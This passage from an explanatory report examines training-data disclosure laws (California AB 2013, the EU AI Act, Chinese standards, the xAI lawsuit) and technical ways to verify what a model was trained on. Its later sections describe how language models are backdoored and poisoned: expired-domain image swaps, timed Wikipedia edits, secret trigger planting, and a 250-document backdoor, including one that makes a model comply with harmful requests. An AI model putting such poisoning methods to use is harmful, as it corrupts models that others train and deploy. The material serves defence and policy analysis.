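2. how they further the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be a general range
4. the types of data points
5. whether they include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information (data about groups of consumers)
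9. whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and for what purpose
10. the period of collection, and whether collection is continuing
11. the dates when the developer first used them
12. whether the developer used synthetic data.

The law exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the law has no exemption for small companies or for models whose weights anyone can download. Fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes what a system does or how well it performs. A kitchenware company that fine-tuned an open model on Kitchen Pages and put the chatbot online could therefore have to publish a summary of its training data.

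None of the twelve topics is about safety. The closest is data cleaning. A developer that had removed instructions for making weapons would have to disclose that it had cleaned the data and why, but not how much of this material it had found or where.

The law also leaves the required level of detail unclear. An early version of the bill required "a description" of the datasets, and legislators weakened this to a high-level summary after companies objected that they would have to reveal trade secrets. The law firm ECJ asks whether a developer could satisfy the first topic by listing a few sources without saying who supplied which dataset. It thinks a single collective summary arguably goes against the law's text and purpose, but some developers may claim that nothing more is required.

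### What companies have published

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, by Judy Hanwen Shen and colleagues at Stanford, compares the first summaries. OpenAI's short document lists public data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to the Gemini chatbot. The statement discloses that some datasets contain personal information and that they "may include or reference material" under copyright. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every topic in the law.

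An investigator could not tell from OpenAI's summary whether marlow77's comment is in the company's training data. The category "publicly available data" covers every recipe site on the web. The dates don't narrow the search either. Popular AI reports that OpenAI gives a start of around 2018 for its data collection, and the summary groups the data for all the company's systems together. The Stanford researchers consider even Anthropic's fuller account too general to protect copyright or personal data.

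Voluntary disclosure appears to have been getting worse before the law took effect. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an independent assessment, grades major developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. Its December 2025 edition reported that the average score had fallen from 58 to about 40 in a year, and that training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95 and was the only company to give outsiders enough detail to reproduce its training data. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

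### The European Union

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The summary must follow a template that the European Commission released in July 2025. Providers must also keep fuller technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office or to national authorities on request.

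The public template divides the data by origin: public datasets, private datasets from third parties, scraped web pages, user data, synthetic data and anything else. Providers have to name the large public datasets. For scraped pages, they must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, though small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Providers also describe how they respected opt-outs and what they did to remove illegal content.

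The domain list is much more useful to an investigator than a phrase like "publicly available data". If it includes a recipe site that marlow77 used, the provider scraped that site. But small sites could easily be among the 90% of domains that the provider doesn't have to list. The list also creates a safety risk, since attackers could use it to find sites worth posting on.

The confidential documentation goes further into how the provider chose and processed the data. Annex XI of the Act requires it to describe the data's type and provenance, how the provider obtained, selected and filtered the data, and how the provider checked for unsuitable sources and biases. Providers of free, open-source models must still publish the summary, but they need this documentation only if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

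Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, so some of the most widely used older models may not have a summary yet.

### China

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to use training data from lawful sources. If regulators inspect a service, the provider must explain the sources, size and types of its training data and how people labelled it. The public has no equivalent right to this information.

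A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, sets out how to check training data. The provider must assess each source before collecting from it, and must not use the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. After collection, the provider must check the data again against the same limit. It must also keep a record for each kind of source: the licence for an open dataset, the contract for a purchased one, and collection records for data it gathered itself. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, adopted this approach in November 2025.

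The 2024 standard also requires providers to test the finished corpus. People examine a random sample of at least 4,000 items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software with keyword lists or classifiers then checks at least 10% of the corpus, and at least 98% of those items must pass. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with political ones such as inciting the subversion of state power. The list also includes discrimination and harm to people's health, so the standard combines censorship with concerns that safety researchers elsewhere would recognize.

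These checks are good at finding sources full of harmful material but poor at finding rare attacks. Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains forty comments by marlow77. A sample of 4,000 documents has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of including any of them. The automated check would cover about four, but it wouldn't flag a sentence about storing garlic on a shelf, which contains no suspicious keyword. The collection records would be more useful, because once someone had noticed the bad advice, a regulator could ask which sites it came from.

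Japan has preferred a voluntary code. In a draft released for comment in late 2025, the government asks developers to publish an outline of their training data or explain why they will not. In the UK, the House of Lords voted for a disclosure duty in 2025, but the government resisted it, and the resulting Act only requires ministers to report on the subject.

### Levels of disclosure

Whether these rules would help an investigation depends on the kind of access they provide. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* separates descriptions of the data (level 1) from access to the data itself (level 2), and divides these into five sublevels. It then identifies the minimum level needed for each of several policy goals, including privacy, copyright and data quality. Poisoning and dangerous capabilities are not among those goals, but the levels can be applied to both.

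| Level | What outsiders get | Investigating marlow77's comment | Investigating a model's knowledge of botulism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | Sources, size, processing | Shows whether the corpus includes recipe sites, if the sources are specific | Suggests where to look |
| 1b. Supply chain information | Collection dates, vendors, licences | Rules out datasets collected before the comment | May identify a supplier of biology texts |
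| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no for a given document | Confirms a comment the investigator already has | Confirms a paper the investigator already suspects |
| 2b. Subset access | Part of the data, such as a sample | Would probably miss it | Gives an estimate of how much microbiology there is |
| 2c. Full access | All the data for one or more stages of training | Allows a search for every copy and rewording | Allows a search for all relevant documents, and experiments without them |

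AB 2013 and the EU's public summary are both at level 1, where an investigator can form a suspicion but cannot confirm it. Membership access is the lowest level that could show whether a particular comment was in the corpus, and the Stanford researchers found no current policy that requires it.

The answer also depends on what the developer counts as a match. A search for identical text would miss reworded comments, while a looser search would also return harmless pages about garlic.

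Random samples are a poor way to look for poisoning. If an investigator received a random 0.1% of the documents in the corpus, the chance that the sample included any of the forty comments would be about 4%. The same sample would give a good estimate of how much of the corpus is about microbiology, because that depends on thousands of documents instead of a few. Finding an attack that nobody has noticed yet would take full access to the corpus.

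### Three gaps between rules and results

The researchers use the term "specification gap" for a mismatch between a law's goals and the information it requires. AB 2013 is a clear example. Its supporters in the legislature hoped to reduce bias, false answers, privacy violations and copyright problems. But someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on their personal details needs membership access, which is a way to check whether specific data was in the training set, and the law only requires developers to give a yes-or-no statement about the datasets in general. Developers can also weight some data more heavily during training, so a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model.

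The enforcement gap is the difference between what the law requires and what companies do. Supporters of AI disclosure often compare it to nutrition labels, which are a discouraging example. When the US Food and Drug Administration tested random products in 1994, 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. Regulators later stopped random testing, and between 1998 and 2008 the agency won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Training data disclosures are harder to check, because a laboratory can measure the vitamins in cereal but nobody can verify a general statement about trillions of tokens just by using the model. More specific claims need the technical checks covered in the next section.

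California has no agency dedicated to enforcing AB 2013. Officials would likely enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets them seek up to $2,500 per violation. Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance. Private parties can sue too, but only if they lost money because of the missing disclosure, and they can't collect the penalties.

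Finally, an accurate disclosure may change nothing, which the researchers call the impact gap. Consumers may not understand it, or may find that every competing model trained on much the same web pages. Companies can also respond by disclosing too much. After the US required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting than for under-reporting. Google's statement that its data "may include" copyrighted material similarly protects the company but gives readers very little information.

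Safety investigations are less exposed to this last problem because they don't depend on millions of consumers reading a summary and switching chatbots. A few researchers with the right access could find a poisoned source and warn everyone who used it.

### Why developers withhold information

Developers have commercial reasons to keep their training data secret. In its complaint against AB 2013, xAI argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI later told the appeal court that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. This argument is reasonable for an unusual dataset that a company paid experts to write, but much weaker for Common Crawl, which competitors already know about.

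Developers also have a reason to withhold information because of copyright. A company that names a pirated book collection in its summary gives evidence to people who might sue it. US courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes, sixty times the maximum penalty for a violation under California's Unfair Competition Law. The Stanford researchers conclude that a developer could rationally choose to break the disclosure law.

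Lawsuits can force developers to disclose more about their training data than transparency laws do. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a court allowed copyright holders to inspect the company's training data. But even under a judge's supervision, it is hard to verify that a disclosure is complete. In a case against Meta, the company identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period, and the judge called the idea that it had used no others "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

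Some information is missing because nobody kept it. California legislators are considering another bill, AB 412, which would require developers to identify the copyrighted works in their training data. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that the necessary information often does not exist. The objection holds for many authors' names, which text extraction can remove, and there is no complete list of copyrighted works to check against because copyright needs no registration. The objection is less convincing for web addresses, which OLMo's developers kept for most of their pretraining documents. An address is usually more useful to a safety team than the copyright owner's name.

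### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now called SpaceXAI, sued California on 29 December 2025. It argued that the law unconstitutionally compels speech, takes its trade secrets and is too vague to follow. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement against the company while the case continued.

The free speech claim depends on how strictly courts should examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. The judge instead treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they help people choose between products, and applied an intermediate test. That test requires the law to directly advance a substantial government interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

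Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that the ruling in California's favor was cautious. The judge thought a consumer could sensibly want to know whether a model had trained on medical data. But he also found "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, since further evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers. The vague summaries that companies have published could be part of that evidence. On whether the law itself was too vague, he noted that it lists what a summary must cover and that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint.

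xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), the company argues that California's only stated interest is "consumer curiosity", which the lower court had itself described as generally insufficient. California replies that people need the information to compare systems and to understand where their biases and limitations might come from. Its lawyers add that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish.

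At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so a ruling need not settle whether the law is constitutional.

xAI's lawsuit against California could affect laws that matter more for safety than the one it challenges. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad free speech ruling for xAI could endanger California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require AI companies to make other disclosures. A ruling based on vagueness or trade secrets would probably do less damage. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organization filed a brief supporting California, expects the state to win. The Knight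 Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should apply a relaxed free speech test to any law that gives the public accurate information about commercial products.

Safety might give California a stronger interest in disclosure than consumer choice does. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes a brief in which researchers and two AI policy groups argue that undisclosed training data can conceal illegal material. But the law has to advance the interest it serves, and a summary with entries like "public internet data" would do little to expose illegal images.

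### Confidential disclosure and safe harbours

Laws can protect trade secrets by requiring developers to give sensitive details only to regulators. The EU and China already do this for some information about training data. Confidential disclosure could let regulators require much more detail, including web addresses, deleted duplicates and the results of safety scans, without revealing it to competitors or attackers. SB 53 takes a related approach by letting developers remove trade secrets from their public disclosures, which LawAI describes as a safety valve that AB 2013 lacks.

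However, the regulator would need staff who can use that detail, and the Stanford researchers doubt that existing agencies have them. Confidentiality also shuts out independent researchers, who often find problems that officials are not looking for. The reports of child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B were possible because the dataset was public.

A compromise would be to let approved researchers search a corpus without downloading it. An investigator could submit marlow77's comment and learn how many similar passages the corpus contains and which sites and dates they come from. Infini-gram and OLMoTrace show that searching trillions of tokens for exact matches is practical. The developer would reveal only the passages relevant to the search, and could log every query to catch a competitor trying to reconstruct the dataset. The main weakness is that the developer runs the search, so a regulator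 would have to inspect the underlying data periodically to check that the results were complete.

Safe harbours address developers' fear of lawsuits. For example, a legislature could prevent copyright holders from using a required disclosure as evidence against the developer. This would remove much of the incentive to be vague, but it would be unfair to creators, whom these laws are partly meant to help. An artist could learn from a disclosure that a company had trained on their work, but be unable to use the disclosure in court.

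A safe harbour limited to safety reports would be easier to justify. It would protect developers who find poisoned or illegal material and report where it came from, but it would not shield them from copyright claims over the rest of their training data. A company that found marlow77's forty comments could warn other developers who had used the same crawl, and the warning could not be used as evidence that the company had copied forty recipe sites.

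## How can an outsider check what a model was trained on?

Disclosure laws are hard to enforce partly because outsiders can rarely check what a company says about its training data. Two kinds of claim need checking. A use claim is that the developer trained the model on a particular item, such as the garlic recipe page. A completeness claim is that the developer used nothing outside a declared list.

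One good piece of evidence can settle a claim that a model was trained on a particular text. Proving that the declared training data is complete is harder, because it requires ruling out every other text, including private ones that no outsider has seen. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer who trains a model on a private dataset and then continues training on the declared one. The record of the later training would be accurate, but the private data would still have shaped the model.

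A novelist who sues an AI company only has to prove that it used her book, but a regulator checking a safety claim often needs evidence that covers all of the training data. For example, if a developer says it left out papers on growing dangerous bacteria, or never used a dataset that turned out to be poisoned, the regulator needs evidence that the material is absent.

### Membership inference

Membership inference uses a model's outputs to test whether a given item was in its training data. Models tend to predict text better if they have trained on it, so the simplest test measures the model's loss (its prediction error) on the text and flags the text if the loss is low. Some texts are easy to predict anyway, so other tests adjust for difficulty. One, called Zlib, accounts for how much ordinary compression software can shrink the text. Another, LiRA, needs more computation. It trains many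 reference models, some with the text and some without, and checks which group the model being tested resembles.

Researchers often evaluate these tests by AUC, the probability that a test gives a randomly chosen training text a higher score than a randomly chosen text the model wasn't trained on. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

Many early results looked good because of a flaw in the comparison. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, takes its training texts from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its unused texts from pages about events in 2023 or later. A test can therefore score well just by detecting which texts describe recent events. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) demonstrated this in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, using "blind" classifiers that never query a model. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best published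 test identified 43.2% of WikiMIA's training texts. A rule based only on the dates mentioned in each text identified 52.3%, and a classifier based on word counts identified 94.7%.

Blind classifiers, which see the text but not the model, beat the best published tests on all eight benchmarks that Das and colleagues examined. Even texts dated one month apart contained clues to their date. Research papers posted in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, were about 25 times more likely than February's to contain "GPT-4" or a file name linked to a conference deadline that month. *SoK* (2024) reports strong differences between training and non-training texts in all six datasets it covers.

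The flawed WikiMIA benchmark is still in use. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.96 on it for a new method, but lower scores on a benchmark where the texts the model trained on are more like those it didn't. Differences in subject can also mislead a test. In *WildTrace* (2026), scores meant to detect training data separated maths problems from general questions with an AUC of 0.95, although the model had trained on neither group.

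Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, made a much fairer comparison using OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They matched training texts with unused ones on vocabulary and, where possible, on quality and date. After matching, a blind classifier did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart. Of the 18 membership tests they tried, the best two reached an average AUC of only 0.68, and one of those was Zlib, among the oldest and simplest. Without matching, AUCs shifted by as much as 0.42, in either direction.

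More computing power doesn't solve the problem. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) examined whether weak results came from weak tests. The researchers trained over 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, to make LiRA as strong as possible. In realistic conditions, with one pass through the data, its AUC stayed below 0.7. Training a small model with two passes through half as much data raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744, so repetition makes a text easier to detect.

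*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons for the weak signal. One pass through a huge dataset may leave little trace of any single text, and texts outside the training data often share phrases with texts in it. Both reasons apply to marlow77's comment, which is a sentence or two of ordinary English in a web crawl.

Some kinds of training data are easier to detect than others. Shi and colleagues found an AUC of 0.88 for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 0.62 for general web pages, averaged over the more effective tests. On the largest model, the AUC for GSM8K was close to 1. But chatbot conversations used for fine-tuning had about the same AUC as web pages, so an investigator can't assume that every small, specialized dataset will be easy to detect.

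### How many hits are real

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 works, and the developer used 10 of them. The test catches 80% of the used works and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Number tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Works the developer used | 10 | 8 |
| Works the developer did not use | 990 | about 10 |

More than half of the regulator's accusations would be false, even though a 1% false-alarm rate sounds low.

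Real tests are also far less accurate than this imaginary one. If the scores of used and unused works follow bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.68 would catch about 5% of the used works at the same false-alarm rate. The regulator would get, on average, about 10 false hits and 0.5 true hits.

For a commercial model, the regulator would not know the test's false-alarm rate. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) explains that measuring it requires training other models in the same way but without the work in question. Outsiders lack the data, training details and money to do this. Running the test on other works the model wasn't trained on is a poor substitute, because the model may predict this particular work well for reasons other than having trained on it.

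Publishing a work can also change the other text that a model trains on. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. The name Harry Potter would still be more familiar to a model that had never trained on the books, because the model would have trained on reviews and fan sites that use it. Similarly, a model might recognize marlow77's advice only because other people had repeated it.

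### Dataset inference

Dataset inference combines weak signals from many texts to test whether a developer trained a model on a whole dataset. The dataset's owner compares the model's average score on published texts with its average on similar unpublished ones, and calculates how likely a gap that large would be by chance. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that needs only the model's written answers. The tester trains one set of reference models with the dataset and another without it, then measures which set the suspect model is closer to.

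Averaging makes the signal clearer, along with any other difference between the groups. If the cook published only the best recipes, a model might find them easier to predict than the unpublished ones even if it hadn't trained on them. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection to comparing a newspaper's articles with their unpublished drafts. Even if dataset inference suggested that a developer used Kitchen Pages, it wouldn't show whether marlow77's comment was in the developer's copy.

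### Canaries, traps and watermarks

Owners can get much stronger evidence if they plant a marker before anyone collects their data. A canary is a random string hidden in a page. Suppose the cook draws one of 1,000 possible codes at random and hides it in the recipe page's HTML. Later, the cook measures a model's loss on all 1,000 codes and ranks them. If the developer never used the page, the model has no information about which code the cook drew. The chance that the real code is among the *k* lowest losses is then at most

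*k* / 1,000

If the real code comes first, the probability of a false alarm is at most 0.1%. This holds for any model, and the cook needs no reference models or guesses about the training data. But the draw must be truly random, and nobody else may copy the code to another page. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier proposal for such strings, called "copyright traps", did not show how to limit the false-alarm rate.

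Data watermarks spread a signal through the text. *LexiMark* (2025) describes a method that replaces certain words with others. When a model had trained on 35% of the marked texts, 50 marked texts and 50 unused ones were enough to get a result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

A developer could hide an ordinary canary by blocking answers that repeat training text. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a secret prompt and answer that never appear in the data. Specially computed passages are added to the data to make the model more likely to give the answer when it receives the prompt. For models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, these passages made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens.

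The owner then checks whether each token of the secret answer is among the model's top 20 predictions. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a single token would match by chance about once in 2,500 tries. The chance of four tokens all matching is about 1 in 36 trillion, and the team's strongest results were far less likely to occur by chance. The technique is a form of data poisoning, so an attacker could use it to plant something harmful.

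Text extraction may delete hidden markers, and deduplication may remove repeated ones. Markers also help only people who prepared, and marlow77 had no reason to mark the comment for investigators. A marker elsewhere on the recipe page could show that the developer used the page, but the extraction software might have dropped the comments.

Zhang and colleagues also accept long verbatim output as evidence. If a short prompt makes a model produce about 50 tokens of distinctive text, chance is not a plausible explanation. The match still doesn't identify the source, because a model can learn a passage from near-copies, as happened in the retraining experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues.

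None of these methods can establish completeness, and a negative result is weak evidence even about the item tested.

### Checking a training transcript

To support a completeness claim, a developer has to preserve evidence during training. Most schemes start with a cryptographic commitment, which *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) compares to a message fixed now and revealed later. The commitment hides the message, and the developer cannot change the message after committing to it.

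Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed an early protocol for large models. The developer gives a trusted verifier a transcript that contains the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints. The verifier then makes three main checks:

1. **Data order.** The developer must calculate the random seed from hashes of all the data. The seed sets the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. Changing one character would change the entire order, which makes it very hard to invent a false dataset that fits a finished model.
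2. **Memorization.** Models remember recent training data especially well for a while. The verifier samples the data declared for each segment of training and checks that the model's memory of it jumps at the next checkpoint.
3. **Retraining.** The verifier repeats suspicious segments and compares the resulting weights with the developer's.

With a 1% sample of the data, the new checks add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting any retraining. Choi and colleagues tested them on a model with 124 million parameters and on published checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion parameters.

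Undeclared data is the hardest problem. The memorization check can't detect it because the verifier doesn't know which texts to test. A large addition to one segment makes the weights move unusually far, and retraining can confirm the suspicion. The team detected additions of 5% from a different source this way. But suppose a developer secretly added forty comments like marlow77's, at 30 tokens each, to one of the test model's 18 segments. They would amount to 1,200 tokens among roughly 490 million. If nothing looked suspicious and the verifier retrained two segments at random, it would have an 11% chance of picking the right one. Even if it did, the difference could be too small to distinguish from the slight variations that hardware causes between runs.

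Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. Retraining every segment would repeat the whole training run.

The verifier also has to see the developer's data and weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests running the checks on a secure cluster with no outside connection or permanent storage. The verifier would hold only hashes, and the developer would load the matching files onto the cluster.

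### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) uses one to prove that a developer fine-tuned a public model on a dataset the developer had committed to. The developer also commits to the training program, including the learning rate and the rules for selecting data. For each step, the developer proves that the examples came from the committed dataset and that the program updated the weights correctly. Software then combines these proofs into one.

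The method covers LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes a similar system. In Akgül and colleagues' tests, each step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, so 1,000 steps would take about five to nine hours. Checking the final proof took less than 0.2 seconds.

Proving pretraining is far from practical. At 16.8 seconds for every 2,048 tokens, proving a run on OLMo's 4.6 trillion pretraining tokens would take about 1,200 years on the same equipment. Updating all of a model's weights is also harder to prove than updating the small matrices. Among the earlier systems compared in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the largest model with proofs of full training steps had 10.1 million parameters, and each step took 882 seconds.

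Liang and colleagues' own system scales to 13 billion parameters because it proves something easier, the loss of a finished model on particular texts. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor chooses the test texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. The main operations take an estimated 131 seconds. An auditor could use marlow77's comment as a test text and be sure that the loss figure was genuine. Inferring from that figure whether the model was trained on the comment would still be membership inference, with all the weaknesses described above.

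### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that even the computer's operating system cannot read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how this protection now extends to the GPUs that run large models. In a process called attestation, the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, and a remote verifier can trace the signature to the manufacturer.

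The training program also has to hash the data and include the result in the signed evidence, because a measurement of the software doesn't identify the data that the software later reads. *PAL\*M* (2026) describes a system for attesting to operations such as fine-tuning a language model, including with datasets too large for protected memory.

Older equipment makes this harder. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that most widely available secure environments are on CPUs, where large-scale training is often impractical. Its design sends the heavy calculations to an ordinary GPU and has the secure CPU recheck a random sample of the results.

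| Method | What the developer commits to | What the verifier checks | Cost | Largest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues' transcript | Data, training order and starting weights | Samples of data and some retrained segments | 1.3% of training compute, plus retraining | 124 million parameters; 1 billion with published checkpoints |
| Zero-knowledge proof of full training | Dataset and training method | A proof for each training step | 882 seconds per step | 10.1 million parameters |
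| Akgül and colleagues' fine-tuning proof | Dataset, starting model and training program | One proof covering all the steps | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step | Language models, LoRA only |
| Hardware attestation | Measurements of the software and data | Signatures from the CPU and GPU | Requires suitable secure hardware | Large language models, for fine-tuning |

### If the developer lies

Statistical tests don't depend on a developer's honesty, but most require access to the model. Many need the probabilities the model assigns to each token, which the developer can refuse to provide. Planted markers are the best option when a developer is uncooperative, as long as the developer doesn't find and delete them.

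Choi and colleagues' protocol can expose a developer who hides a large dataset, but not one who hides a few documents. Faking a result is much harder with zero-knowledge proofs or secure hardware, because it would require breaking the cryptography or the chip. A dishonest developer would be more likely to bypass these checks, for example by starting from a model already trained on secret data, proving the fine-tuning honestly, and then putting a different model online. Balan and colleagues found in 2025 that nobody had yet built a system that verified every stage, from the raw data to the answers users receive.

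These proofs can show that the developer trained on the named dataset, which a signed dataset record can't. Neither shows whether the data is good, so a proof for Kitchen Pages would be valid even with marlow77's comment in the dataset.

A regulator may be able to show that a developer's declared dataset is incomplete, even without a way to verify that a dataset is complete. Suppose a website about dangerous bacteria contains a hidden canary, a code chosen at random from 100,000 possibilities, and a developer commits to a dataset that doesn't include the site. If the finished model ranks the real code as the most likely of the 100,000, the developer would have to explain how text from the site, or from a copy of it, got into the model. A model that wasn't trained on the code would have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of ranking it first. This test would work only for sites that had planted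 a canary before they were crawled.

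## Can provenance records stop or trace data poisoning?

A developer may be able to prove that they trained a model on Kitchen Pages, but that doesn't rule out that someone has poisoned Kitchen Pages. Provenance records can help a developer reject altered data before training and help an investigator find the source of an attack afterwards. The records work best when the attacker changes something that the dataset's maintainer has already recorded.

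### Changed pages and timed edits

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions. The maintainers don't distribute the images because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, so each user downloads them later. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could exploit this delay. When a website's owner lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and put different images at the old addresses. The dataset's list stays the same, but anyone who then downloads the images gets the attacker's versions.

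By buying expired domains that had hosted images, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in any one of ten datasets for no more than $60 a year. The researchers bought some of these domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of a 400-million-image dataset and trained an image model on it. These replacements made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

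They found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack. One domain fitted the pattern, but its new owner was a domain trader who answered every request with an advert.

Their second attack concerned Wikipedia. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but AI developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. If someone makes a bad edit just before a snapshot, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live page. The snapshot schedule was predictable enough that an attacker could have poisoned an estimated 6.5% of English articles. This estimate does not account for account blocks or limits on editing. Of the 35 other language editions the team examined, 22 were more exposed than the English one.

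### Hashes and delayed snapshots

Stored hashes prevent the first attack. The maintainer computes a hash of each image when adding it to the list, and the download software discards any file that doesn't match. Maintainers of six of the datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. Carlini's team also added a hash-checking option to the most popular download tool.

As with content credentials, even harmless changes such as resizing make a hash check fail. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard 62% of the images still available. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image whose perceptual hash matches the original's.

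A developer who keeps a copy of every image avoids the problem because they don't need to download it again. But keeping copies brings back the storage costs and legal risks that led maintainers to publish lists instead of images.

The researchers proposed two changes to Wikipedia's snapshots. One is to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so an attacker who couldn't predict when an article would be copied would usually edit it too early or too late. This would protect about 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24). The other is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections by trusted moderators before releasing it. Extending the review window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither method works as well for articles that few people read, or for subtle errors that look correct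 to a moderator.

These defences need a trusted earlier version. A general web crawl such as Common Crawl has none, and no moderator reviews it, so these defences would not catch a comment like marlow77's.

### How many documents an attack needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents regardless of the size of the model or its training set. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would have made larger models harder to poison because they train on more data. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. The documents taught a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a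 model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger. In this case, the model would produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest, but it did not work with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data.

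Judging sources by how much data they supply is risky because the number of documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the corpus grows. Suppose a developer with a billion documents reviews every website that supplies more than 0.01% of them. The threshold is 100,000 documents, so an attacker could put all 250 poisoned documents on one small site without coming near it. If the corpus doubles, the threshold rises to 200,000 documents, but the attacker still needs only about 250. The EU's list of the largest scraped domains has the same weakness.

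A fixed limit on the number of documents from each unreviewed source would not loosen as the corpus grows, but an attacker could get around it by using more sites.

The figure of 250 poisoned documents applies to a simple backdoor that makes a model output gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning the model. In smaller experiments, they trained an existing model to switch from English to German, and the number of poisoned documents again mattered more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean data gradually weakened that backdoor. They also tested a more dangerous backdoor, which made a model comply with harmful requests, but only by poisoning the fine-tuning data.

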